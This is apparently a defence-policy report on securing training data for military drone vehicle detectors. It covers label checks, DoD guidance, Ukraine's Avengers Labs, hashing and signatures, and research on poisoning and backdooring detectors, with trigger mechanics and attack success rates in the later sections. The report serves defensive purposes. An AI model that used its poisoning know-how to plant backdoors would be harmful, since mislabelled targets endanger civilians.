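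Before training starts, the buyer draws 1,000 labelled vehicles at random, each from a different image. Two people who did not label the set check the class names, and a third settles disagreements. The buyer rejects the set if more than four names are wrong. The same people search 500 random images for vehicles without a box, and the buyer rejects the set if more than 5% of the vehicles lack one. At least a fifth of the images must show villages, and at least a fifth must date from October or November. The supplier corrects a rejected set at its own cost, and the buyer then draws a new sample.

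These numbers are illustrative, but the limit of four wrong names follows from the aim of rarely accepting a set in which 1% of all class names are wrong. A sample of 1,000 from such a set would contain ten errors on average, and four or fewer only about 3% of the time. A sample of 300 gives similar protection if the buyer rejects the set after a single error, but a good supplier's set with only 0.2% wrong names would then fail about 45% of the time, compared with about 5% for the larger sample.

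The check works well for careless errors but poorly for sabotage. If an intruder changed 100 labels in an otherwise correct set of 100,000, the sample would contain one of them on average, and the set would almost certainly pass. Finding deliberate changes takes other methods, which the plan has to schedule for the training stage.

Each threshold also has to be met separately. Veprytska and Kharchenko list qualities that the AI in their drone needs, including accuracy, explainability and lawfulness, and suggest adding the ratings together into one overall score. With such a score, a high rating for explainability can make up for poor accuracy.

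### What the US guide asks of programme and security staff

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) covers many of the same decisions for all the department's AI systems, including weapons. The department wants system owners to begin by recording which types of information the system will handle and what happens to each from creation to disposal. They then use this record to decide how important confidentiality, integrity and availability are to the mission.

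Programme staff also write security standards into contracts, collect documents on the origin and reliability of the data, and hold suppliers to the department's own standards. They work with data engineers, security staff and lawyers to start a data security plan before any purchase and update it as the use changes. Before the system enters service, they define the conditions for retraining the model and decide when it will stop learning.

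Security staff join when design work begins so that they can help set the requirements. The guide gives them tables that match ATLAS threats to standard security controls. The tables list 15 controls for the design stage, including provenance, supplier reviews and tamper detection. Developers are to ask the authorising official, who decides whether a system may operate, exactly what must be confirmed at each gate.

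All this is guidance, and each part of the Department of Defense may carry out the underlying policy in its own way. The department concedes there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much security evidence is enough, and it leaves standards for model performance to other documents. In principle, a detector that misses most vehicles could have every recommended security control in place.

In September 2025, the department also replaced the Risk Management Framework, on which the guide is based, criticizing its static checklists and manual processes, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025). The planning tasks appear to remain, since the Department of Defense's chart of the new system, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, assigns the old framework's first three steps to the design phase.

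The US defence authorisation act of December 2025 requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures, by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Another section of the act will bring AI security requirements into defence contracts, but Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that it sets no deadline. A programme planning now cannot wait for either and has to write its own thresholds.

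### A targeting model and a flight-planning tool

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the department's purchasing rules explain how staff should make these decisions. They applied a method called Policy Scenario Analysis to the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main procedure for buying software. The analyst invents a realistic programme, takes it through the actual rules and notes whether they give staff enough direction at each decision.

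The study uses two such programmes. One is an AI model that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other is a conventional tool that calculates fuel-efficient routes from aircraft data, weather and airspace restrictions. Both follow the same procedure, so any difference in how well the rules fit them should come from the AI. The analyst took each programme through five episodes and rated the rules for the targeting model as explicit, partial or absent.

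| Episode | Rules for the targeting model | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Provenance, label quality, versions, data for retraining |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if staff also find the supplementary AI guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data and model |
| Maintenance | Partial | When to retrain or seek a new authorisation |
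| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review that confirms it |

The same rules were generally sufficient for the flight-planning tool in every episode. Its weather and airspace data come from services that already have owners and update schedules, whereas a set of training images has neither until the programme assigns an owner and sets a schedule. An engineer can also recalculate a bad route from the same inputs, but if the targeting model recommends the wrong object and nobody recorded which data and model went into that release, investigators may be unable to tell whether poisoned data or a fault in the code caused the error.

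One analyst assigned all the ratings, so nobody knows whether a second would agree. The study covers what the rules specify, not what programme offices do. Its list of 20 governing documents omits the tailoring guide. Including the guide might have improved the ratings for provenance and retraining, but only partly, because it tells staff to set retraining conditions without supplying any. Lugo and Davis also caution that their findings may apply less to autonomous systems, because their targeting model always has a human operator.

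### Rights to reuse the data and retrain the model

The study's most practical warning is that a programme can obtain enough rights to field its first model but not enough to retrain it. For example, the buyer of the reconnaissance drone might receive only the finished model, then find two years later that the enemy has repainted its trucks and the supplier has gone out of business or doubled its price. Without the original images, a second company could adapt the model to new pictures but could not check the old labels, and the model might get worse at recognising the vehicles it was first trained on.

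US policy already requires programmes to plan early for the rights they will need. According to Lugo and Davis, it does not specify which data a supplier must hand over for retraining, so they propose adding an "AI Data Annex" to each programme's data strategy to specify this. For the reconnaissance drone, the contract should require the supplier to deliver the original images, the labels, the labelling instructions and the training settings, each with a version number, and should allow other contractors to use them for retraining. It should also state what triggers retraining, how quickly the supplier must respond, what retraining costs and which tests the new version must pass before it replaces the old one. The buyer should own the test images and keep them from the supplier so that no model is trained on them.

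Suppliers may resist, since a labelled dataset is often their advantage over competitors. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* warns contractors that the department may ask to buy government-purpose rights even for commercial products. These rights generally let the government share data with other contractors for government work but not for commercial use, so the supplier keeps its civilian market. The buyer has the most bargaining power before signing, while several suppliers are still competing.

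The rights also need an owner who remains after the project ends. Once the development team disbands, someone still has to pay for storage, approve each new use and fix wrong labels. If the contract names only the project office, those duties may lapse just as the first retraining is due.

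## Collecting, labelling and sharing battlefield data

Suppose the reconnaissance drone from the planning example films a truck parked beside a barn. One frame of that video may end up in a training set, but several people and computers handle it first, and any of them can lose, change or leak it.

| Step | What can go wrong | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The clock or position is wrong, or the truck is a decoy | Comparison with the flight log; a second source for the object |
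| Transfer | Someone swaps or drops frames on the way to the archive | Hashes computed at both ends; a count of frames |
| Classification | A clerk rates the footage as less sensitive than it is | A second person's review of a sample before release |
| Labelling | The labeller overlooks the truck or gives it the wrong class | A second, independent set of labels; test images with known answers |
| Review | The reviewer approves labels without looking | Deliberate errors hidden among the labels to review |
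| Signing | Someone signs the wrong version or steals a key | Verification against the list of valid keys and the expected version |
| Storage | An administrator changes or deletes old entries | Append-only record, with a copy of its latest hash held elsewhere |
| Access | A user copies images that the work does not require | Access log; limits on what may leave the system |

The transfer check detects only changes made after the first hash is computed. If a cheap drone records nothing on board, the ground station computes that hash, so the check misses any change made before the data arrived there. A camera that signs its own frames would close this gap, but it puts a signing key on an aircraft that the enemy may shoot down and recover. Each aircraft then needs its own key, which the unit revokes when it loses the aircraft.

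When battlefield data is classified, secrecy conflicts with provenance. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" calls security the primary concern, because training footage can reveal where units operate and how they choose targets. Deleting the coordinates from a frame protects the unit, but testers need them to judge which terrain the dataset covers. The archive can store the original under restricted access and the cleaned copy as a new entry that refers to the original. The NSA recommends a new entry for every lasting change to an image, even a crop or a resize.

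### Labelling and review

Walrus also told Euromaidan Press that labelling, cleaning and training are the slowest and most expensive parts of the work, and that good labels matter far more than a good model. A programme therefore has to choose which labels to check and how.

In most of the civilian image collections that Penquitt and colleagues checked, missing boxes were more common than wrong class names. A reviewer who only confirms or rejects existing boxes will never find the missing ones and may add new errors, as the group's pedestrian study showed.

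Double labelling deals with both kinds of error. Two people label the same image independently, and a third settles any differences. The overlap between their labels can also be used to estimate how many objects both missed. Suppose one labeller finds 80 vehicles, the other finds 75, and 60 appear in both sets. The second labeller found 60 of the first one's 80, or 75%. If the second labeller also found 75% of all the vehicles, the images contain about 75 ÷ 0.75 = 100. Together the two found 80 + 75 − 60 = 95, so about five remain unlabelled. The number missed is probably higher, because people tend to overlook the same half-hidden vehicles. Double labelling also fails when both people follow the same mistaken instruction.

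Seeded images are a cheaper check. The programme mixes images with known answers into each labeller's work and counts the mistakes. This exposes careless labellers, but a saboteur stands out only if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as always labelling the same civilian vehicle as military. Suppose a labeller handles 10,000 images, 200 of them seeded, and deliberately mislabels 100 without knowing which are seeded. There is an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 is seeded, but on average only about two will be. An honest labeller with a 2% error rate would get about four of the 200 wrong anyway, so two more mistakes would be hard to notice.

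Separation of duties works better against insiders. One person labels an image and another approves it, neither chooses which images to handle, and the archive's administrator holds no labeller's signing key. Suppose two of 20 labellers conspire to change 100 particular images. If labellers could choose their own work, the pair could take all 100. If software instead picks two people at random for each image, the chance that it picks both conspirators is 1 in 190, so they would probably control at most one of the 100 images.

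Full double labelling is rarely practical. At the pedestrian study's rate of 125 seconds per box, a careful review of 5 million frames with one box each would take almost 100 person-years. A sensible compromise is to double-label the classes whose confusion would endanger civilians, such as pickups and army trucks, and a random sample of the rest. Random assignment takes almost no extra effort and can apply to every image.

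### Hashes, signatures and append-only records

A toy hash of four pixels, with the values 12, 200, 45 and 90, starts at zero. For each pixel, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the pixel's value and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The result is 833. Changing the third pixel from 45 to 46, a difference too small to see, changes the result to 864. This hash has only 997 possible results, so a forger could soon find another picture that gives 833. SHA-256, a widely used standard, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, too many for a forger to find a match by trial and error.

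A hash depends on the file's exact contents, so even saving the same picture with stronger compression changes the hash. The archive can tell from a mismatch that the file differs from the original, but not whether anyone meant harm.

To sign the label on an image of a truck, the labeller's software computes a hash of the image and label together and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature has to cover both the image and the label because, if they were signed separately, an intruder could swap the labels of two images and every signature would still verify.

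In an append-only record, nobody may overwrite an entry, and each new entry contains the hash of the one before. NSA wants such a record so that no single party can alter data undetected. Suppose entry 57 records the label "truck" and entry 58 records the reviewer's approval. If an administrator later changes "truck" to "tank", the hash of entry 57 no longer matches the one in entry 58. An administrator who controlled the whole system might recompute every later entry, so a separate office should keep a copy of each day's last hash. Developers should check the database's certificate before every training run and, if the check fails, stop and audit the whole database. The agencies accept that an archive may have to delete outdated material, but it can keep the deleted image's hash so that the chain remains intact.

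Anyone who wants to prove that one frame belongs to a large signed set can use a hash tree. The archive hashes each frame, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight frames there are three rounds. To prove that frame 3 belongs to the set, the archive supplies the hash of frame 4, the joint hash of frames 1 and 2, and the joint hash of frames 5 to 8. The checker combines these with the hash of frame 3 and compares the result with the signed root. In general:

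hashes needed = log₂(number of frames), rounded up

For 5 million frames this gives 23 hashes, because 2²² is about 4.2 million and 2²³ about 8.4 million. At 32 bytes each, the proof is 736 bytes, whereas a list of all the frames' hashes would be 160 megabytes. The checker also doesn't need to see any other frame, which helps when the archive is secret.

None of this shows whether the label was correct when someone signed it. If the labeller drew a box around the barn and called it a truck, the 23 hashes would still prove that the wrong label belongs to the set.

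### When a signature method fails

A dataset may stay in use after its signatures stop being secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

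The NSA recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training data in 2025, but schemes designed to resist quantum computers can also fail. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens one such scheme, HAWK. The attack affects no system in service, but the owner of a dataset with older signatures cannot tell from this finding whether those signatures are still safe.

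An archive therefore has to be able to replace its signature method. It should store the method's name with each signature, and the owner should sign again with a new method while the old signature still counts as proof. With a hash tree, one new signature on the root covers all 5 million frames, and also the labellers' original signatures if the tree includes them. If the owner waits until someone has broken the old method, a forger can sign a false dataset and backdate it, and only a dated copy of the root held by someone else would expose the forgery. If the hash method becomes unsafe, the owner has to compute new hashes from the original images.

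New methods cannot make stolen footage secret again. An enemy who copies encrypted video today can keep it until someone breaks the encryption.

### Avengers Labs

Ukraine's defence ministry shares its battlefield data through Avengers Labs, a platform on which companies train their own models. The legal basis is Resolution No. 310, which the government adopted on 12 March 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, describes millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. By August the ministry had reported 5 million frames, or roughly 50 to 500 per flight on average. That eases the concern about near-duplicates, but the number of places and individual vehicles in the data is still unknown.

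Companies train models on the frames in a secure computing environment from which they cannot download the dataset, according to Livingstone's Defense News report, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026). The ministry also anonymises the data and releases them after a delay to protect soldiers still fighting. The archive is stored in an encrypted cloud outside Ukraine, according to Channel 24's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of New York Times reporting. The trained models do leave the platform. More than 30 Ukrainian companies train there, and three of the resulting products are already in combat use, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026).

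To join the scheme, a company must own no business in Russia, and its owners and managers must have no ties to the country. The company must not be under Ukrainian or international sanctions, and it may not be located or operate in occupied territory. The law firm Asters explains the rest of the procedure in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026). The scheme is open to existing defence contractors, among others, and the ministry reviews each proposal within 30 days. The company then signs an agreement that covers confidentiality, liability, the use of subcontractors and how the ministry will monitor compliance. The resolution expressly forbids direct access that would let anyone extract or copy the content.

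Ukrainian companies get the data free. Companies from allied countries do too, but they must license any software they build with it to the Ukrainian army, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays the same New York Times report. The "videos" in the headline are the ministry's 5 million frames.

The four admission criteria that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence summarised are meant to keep out hostile owners. None of them covers a company's computer security, although a spy or someone with a stolen password can get into a firm whose owners are trustworthy.

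Britain was the first foreign partner. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an AI agreement in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* names three British start-ups in the first pilot projects, one of which uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard military bases. A defence source told Janes that Britain was also considering using the data for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). In September the British defence ministry invited up to 12 companies to propose projects, mainly for drones that must work with a poor radio link or without satellite navigation. The companies get access only after Ukrainian export-control checks, according to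 LB.ua. Denmark followed with a letter of intent on 18 November (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026, *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI*).

In these announcements the ministry does not say how long the delay is or what its anonymisation removes. It also does not say who labels the frames, how many labels are wrong, whether anyone signs the dataset or who inspects a model before it leaves. Keeping the delay secret is reasonable, since an enemy could use the figure. Withholding the label error rate from the companies is harder to justify, because they cannot browse the archive to measure it themselves.

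The ministry could solve much of this without releasing any frames. It could let outside reviewers check a random sample inside the secure environment, and it could give each company the signed root of the dataset version it used. If the ministry later found a batch of wrong labels, it would know which models to retrain.

The only performance figure from a user of the platform is ambiguous. Fakti.bg cites a company head who said his model's rate of false signals during training was below 5%. If he meant that fewer than 5% of the model's reports were false, its precision was above 95%. But if he meant that it wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of harmless objects, its precision could be as low as about 15% in the earlier example, which had 100 military objects among 10,000 and a recall of 90%.

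### What a trained model could reveal

A company that leaves with a trained model still takes some information about the footage. The model's list of classes shows what the data's owner cares about, as it did for the Russian module that researchers recovered from wreckage. Anyone who has the model can also run it on their own pictures to learn which vehicles, camouflage and terrain it handles badly, which hints at what the archive lacks. An attacker can also analyse the model's outputs to work out details of its training data. NSA warns that this technique, called model inversion, can expose confidential information.

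A detector outputs boxes and class names, so it probably reveals less about its training images than a model that generates pictures. Its size also limits how many images it can hold. A detector with 3 million parameters of four bytes each takes up 12 megabytes. At 100 kilobytes per compressed frame, it could hold only about 120 of the 5 million frames, even if someone had deliberately built it to smuggle them out. Those frames could still do damage if they showed a defensive position, so the ministry needs to inspect the training code and limit the size and number of files that leave.

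The ministry can measure a model's leakage before releasing it. Testers receive the model and a mixture of frames, half of them from the training set, and guess which half that is. If they are right about half the time, this test has found no leak. If they do much better, developers can remove near-duplicates, which a model tends to memorise, or use differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single example has much influence on the result. NSA notes that differential privacy can reduce accuracy.

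The agencies also advise classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input. A combat drone's owner cannot protect the model at the level of its training data, because the enemy will eventually recover a model from a crashed drone. The safer course is to assume that the enemy will get every onboard model and to exclude footage from training if its exposure would be unacceptable.

### A library of footage for sale

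Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, instead offers its library under licence to approved users in Ukraine, the United States and other NATO countries. The library includes more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine, which the company has already labelled and validated, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’*. If users receive the files themselves, as buyers of such libraries normally do, they can check the labels, which users of Avengers Labs cannot do. But the seller then has to trust every buyer to keep the files secure.

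The main gap is provenance, because the company's chief executive, Peter Kant, did not disclose where the footage came from. A buyer who doesn't know the source cannot tell whether someone edited a clip before the company acquired it. Some of the same flights might also be in Avengers Labs. A developer who trained on one collection and tested on the other could then unknowingly test on scenes from the training data, and ordinary hashes would not reveal the overlap if either owner had recompressed the video.

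At 30 frames a second, 500,000 hours of video contain 54 billion frames, more than 10,000 times as many as Avengers Labs holds. One person labelling a frame every second would need about 1,700 years. The company must have labelled only selected frames or used software for much of the work. A buyer should ask which, because a labelling program repeats its mistakes in every similar frame.

NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a seller who never checked the data can sign it in good faith. For the reconnaissance drone, the contract should also require a hash for every file, the label error rate in a random sample and, under a confidentiality agreement, the source of each recording.

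### Footage scraped from the internet

Developers can also scrape images from websites and social media, which means collecting them with automated programs. Scraping costs little, but outsiders control the sources. Many large public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images anew. Some of the domain names in these lists expire over time. In split-view poisoning, someone buys an expired domain name and replaces the images behind it, so later users download something different from what the list's makers saw.

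NSA, drawing on research from 2023, reports that control over enough of a dataset to poison it effectively often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a public list of web images and captions. That money buys domain names that host some of the images, which may not be enough to poison a drone's detector. A cheap remedy is for the list's makers to publish a hash for each image and for users to discard any download that does not match. Users then lose some harmless images that a website has merely resized, and the hash gives no protection if an image was already false when the makers added it.

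Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages on a known schedule, so in a related attack, someone can insert false material just before a copy is made. The, copy then keeps that material even after editors correct the live page. NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Drone developers seldom train on encyclopaedia articles, but they may adapt a pretrained model whose makers did.

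Data that a program gathers from the open web has no original list to compare it with. The agencies suggest trusting an image and its caption only if they appear on many websites. That works poorly for war footage, because hundreds of channels may repost a clip from a single source within hours. Russian sources also increasingly use AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim ground that Russian forces have not taken, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026). These videos are meant to deceive viewers, but a scraper would collect them too. NSA recommends that organisations not use web-crawled data if they lack the resources to check it.

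Scraping also affects those who publish footage, and a secure archive cannot protect footage that its contributors have also posted online. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small, probably freelance team in Russia that trained a model for military drones on scraped Ukrainian combat video. Anthropic does not say where the team found the video, but in CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone* (2026), the researcher John R. Heckman lists several possible sources, including soldiers' Telegram channels and the archives of journalists and investigators.

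Armed forces can delay publishing footage, remove its coordinates and lower its resolution, which makes it harder to train a model to recognise small objects. But as Heckman points out, people also publish such footage to document attacks and support war crimes investigations, and a blurred clip is weaker evidence. An archive can publish the edited clip with a hash of the original and restrict access to the original. If investigators later need the full recording, they can use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it since publication.

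## Training: detecting poisoned examples and backdoors

Hashes and signatures cannot reveal a label that was false when someone signed it, or a scraped picture that an outsider altered before the team collected it. Training is the last stage at which a team can fix the problem by removing such an example. After that, the example's effect is somewhere in the model's millions of parameters, and nobody knows which ones to change.

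### General damage and backdoors

In the earlier example of a rule that separates cars from trucks by length, one false label moved the limit from 6 metres to about 7.5. The rule then misclassified some ordinary trucks, and a tester with enough trucks would have noticed. This damage is general degradation, which honest labelling errors also cause.

Now suppose the rule has a second adjustable number, which it subtracts from the length of any vehicle that carries a certain mark. The training set holds the same three cars and three trucks with correct labels, plus an 8-metre truck that carries the mark and is falsely labelled "car". Training can fit all seven examples by keeping the limit at 6 metres and subtracting 3 for the mark, so that the marked truck counts as 5 metres long. The rule then has a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger. It classifies unmarked vehicles as before, so a test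 without marked vehicles shows no fault.

A detector has millions of adjustable numbers, more than enough to store such an exception. The exception is also easy to learn because the trigger appears with the false answer in every poisoned example.

### Renamed, hidden and invented objects

Most research on backdoors concerns classifiers, which assign one class to a whole image. A detector outputs many boxes, each with a position, a class and a score, so an attacker has more outputs to manipulate. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three effects. The detector can locate an object correctly but misclassify it, miss an object, or report one that does not exist. On a drone, misclassification could turn a civilian car into a reported target, and a false detection could place a target in an empty yard. When the detector misses an object, the operator has no box on the screen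 to question.

Hiding an object from a detector is harder than making the detector mislabel it. Before the final filtering, a detector usually produces several overlapping candidate boxes for each object, each with a score for every class. One wrong score above the threshold is enough to mislabel the object, but hiding it requires every score on all those boxes to stay below the threshold.

Defences designed for classifiers often look for a trigger that switches the whole image to one class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns that such defences do not automatically work on detectors. A buyer should therefore ask whether a supplier tested its defence on a detector, and against which of the three effects.

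### Altered images and altered labels

Poisoned examples also differ in whether the attacker changed the label or the picture. A person can spot a false label by comparing it with the picture, but this check misses clean-label attacks, which alter the picture and leave the correct label in place. *HalluProbe* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, notes that clean-label attacks evade screening for wrong labels but generally have a weaker effect.

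Poisoning attacks that use correctly labelled images can still be strong against classifiers. In *Checkerboard* (2026), altering 20 such images, or 0.04% of a standard training set of small photographs, gave a success rate of up to 95.72%. A random sample of 1,000 images from that set would miss all 20 about two-thirds of the time.

What an attacker can change depends on their role in producing the data. Someone who posts pictures for developers to scrape controls the images but usually not the bounding boxes, which the developers' own labellers draw. A dishonest labeller can change only the labels, while an archive administrator or the seller of a finished dataset may be able to change both. A programme that checks only images or only labels can therefore miss attacks on the other.

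### TNO's experiment with military vehicles

There is little public research on poisoned military detectors. For *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) had to assemble their own dataset, MilCivVeh, from public pictures. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank.

The team poisoned the training images with a modified version of BadDet, an attack on detectors that Chan and colleagues published in 2022. It adds a visible patch to an image and changes the labels to a class of the attacker's choice, in this case "military truck". The researchers trained two detectors from the YOLO family and counted how often the patch led to a report of a military truck. They also measured performance on clean images with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

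F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Share of images poisoned | Detector | Highest success rate | F1 on clean images in that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | YOLOv3 | – | 94.2% |
| None | YOLOv10 | – | 94.9% |
| 20% | YOLOv10 | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| 30% | YOLOv3 | 28.9% | 80.1% |
| 30% | YOLOv10 | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| 40% | YOLOv3 | 52.2% | 71.5% |
| 40% | YOLOv10 | 49.5% | 69.1% |

Even these rates probably overstate the attack's success. The detectors often classified objects as military trucks about as frequently in clean images as in images with the patch, and sometimes more frequently. The false labels alone may have caused most of the errors, in which case the attack degraded the detectors generally and created hardly any backdoor. The two most successful runs had 40% of the images poisoned, and a test on correctly labelled images would also reveal a drop of more than 20 points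 in F1. The experiment still shows the danger of large-scale mislabelling, because misclassifying a civilian car as a military truck is equally dangerous with or without a trigger.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that poisoning attacks on detectors are underdeveloped. They add that the stealthier clean-label methods would pose a much greater risk if attackers could transfer them from classifiers to detectors.

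### How reconstruction error exposes an altered image

The team next looked for a way to find the poisoned images without using the detector. It first tried four methods from factory inspection, which learn what a flawless product looks like and flag anything different. Three of them, EfficientAD, PatchCore and CFA, did no better than chance on COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, so the team did not test them on military vehicles. Pictures of one product on an assembly line are nearly identical, but street scenes vary so much that a patch is only one of many unusual features.

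The fourth, PaDiM, did little better. PAD, which searches for patches that do not fit their surroundings, worked fairly well on MilCivVeh but poorly on COCO. It was also so slow that the researchers ran it on only a tenth of the COCO images.

AutoDetect, the team's own method, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. The researchers trained the autoencoder on COCO, so it rebuilds ordinary scenery well and unfamiliar patterns badly. For each new image, AutoDetect subtracts the rebuilt version from the original, pixel by pixel. It averages the difference over small squares and uses the highest average as the image's score. It flags the image if that score is far enough above the errors found in a set of clean images.

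Suppose the average difference is 5 units over ordinary scenery and 20 over a patch. A square that lies entirely on the patch scores 20 and stands out. If the patch fills only a sixth of the square, the average is 7.5, and gravel or foliage might also score that high. The method therefore worked best when the squares were the same size as the patch, and performed close to chance when the patch was much smaller.

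The study measures success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | MilCivVeh | COCO | VOC2007, another set of everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| PAD | 0.902 | 0.633 | 0.725 |
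| PaDiM | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.555 |

These are good results for a method that needs neither the detector nor examples of the attack. However, half of the test images were poisoned, far more than a real archive would contain. The reference set for MilCivVeh held only 99 clean images. Even if none of 99 clean images raised an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, or 30,000 false alarms per million clean images.

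Most of the pictures show vehicles from the ground, and the team added the patches digitally instead of photographing real ones. The team also did not retrain a detector after removing the flagged images, so nobody knows how much the screening would have helped. AutoDetect is a promising first filter for a drone programme, but it needs a new test on aerial images.

### Whether altered data is enough

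TNO's attack was weak, but *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader view of the threat poisoned images pose to detectors. It compares older attacks, which alter only the training data, with a new one in which the attacker also controls the training process and can change how the software calculates the error. The table shows how often three detectors trained on COCO missed an object with the trigger under each attack.

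| Detector | Older method UBA, data only | Older method Align, data only | BadDet+, control of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 28.7% | 33.4% | 97.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 44.4% | 38.2% | 98.5% |
| DINO | 97.9% | 32.2% | 97.6% |

On FCOS, controlling training roughly tripled the attack's success rate and lowered average precision on clean images by only 1.2 points. Modified versions of the older methods reached 35% and 55%. Poisoning a larger share of the data did not reliably close the gap and often damaged normal performance.

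The exception is DINO, on which UBA was as effective as BadDet+ without any access to training. UBA also lowered average precision on clean images from 50.4 to 41.6, while BadDet+ lowered it to 44.4. A buyer would notice UBA's drop only by comparing the model with a clean one.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone is unreliable, but another of their results weakens that conclusion. They tested attacks meant to cause traffic signs to be mislabeled by YOLOv5, which belongs to the model family that Ukrainian developers adapt. The original BadDet attack succeeded in 97% of cases, and the model still detected the true class in only 3%. BadDet+ did slightly worse.

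*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger counter-evidence. The attacker changes labels in 1.5% of the images but does not alter the images themselves or the training process. The trigger is something that already occurs in ordinary scenes. On real video, the attack made the detector misclassify a person or miss them entirely, with an average success rate above 95% for each, while average precision on clean images fell by less than one point. The attack also evaded three existing defences, one of which caught only 1 of 30 hidden objects. These results show that an attacker can sometimes succeed by changing labels alone, but the tests cover only one kind of scene and two YOLO models, so the attack may not work on every detector.

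In May 2026, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues repeated their earlier conclusion in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, calling BadDet+ the only attack that reliably makes objects disappear. Neither of the group's two papers tests CIS-BA. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that several older data-only attacks are unreliable, that their success depends heavily on the detector, and that attacks succeed much more consistently when the attacker controls training.

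An image screen such as AutoDetect would find nothing in the CIS-BA data, because the pictures are genuine, but a label check might reveal the poisoning. If reviewers checked every label in 1,000 random images against the picture, they would find an average of about 15 affected images, with a less than 0.1% chance of finding four or fewer. Renamed objects would stand out, since honest labellers seldom make such mistakes. Deleted boxes would be much harder to recognise as sabotage, because COCO's labellers had already left so many objects without a box.

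### Success rates that mislead

Researchers usually count a renaming attack as successful if the detector reports the attacker's class. But a detector can report two classes for the same object, so an attack can meet this criterion without replacing the true class. When Dunnett and colleagues tested BadDet on COCO, it succeeded by this measure in about 99% of cases on all three detectors. Yet FCOS still reported the true class in 76% of cases, and the other two detectors did so in 45% and 58%. With BadDet+, the detectors still reported the true class in at most 3% of cases.

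How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. An enemy who wants a tank to pass as a car fails if the screen also labels it a tank. But the extra false box may be enough to make a civilian car look like a military truck, particularly on a drone whose mission logic searches for permitted targets and ignores everything else. An assessor should ask for both rates, and the software should treat any object with two conflicting classes as unidentified.

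The trigger's position can also distort the figures. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested an older attack that made objects disappear in 96.66% of cases when the trigger appeared in the same place as in training. The rate averaged 16.15% across many places in the image. They report a much higher average for their own attack, which assumes a malicious model provider with full control of training.

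Attacks also succeed less often when the trigger is physical rather than digital. In tests by Dunnett and colleagues on photographs of real traffic signs, BadDet+ hid between 60% and 85% of the signs, compared with 93% to 98% when they inserted the same trigger digitally. A defence that lowers a 97% success rate under ideal conditions may therefore work better or worse against an attack in the field.

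### Protecting the training process

The training process needs at least as much protection as the images. Even if the dataset is signed and clean, an attacker who controls training can add poisoned examples after the archive has been checked, change how the error is calculated, or replace the finished model file. Abbasi and colleagues add that direct changes to a model's parameters may leave no clear trace in the training data and can survive later training. Models from outside sources therefore need their own checks.

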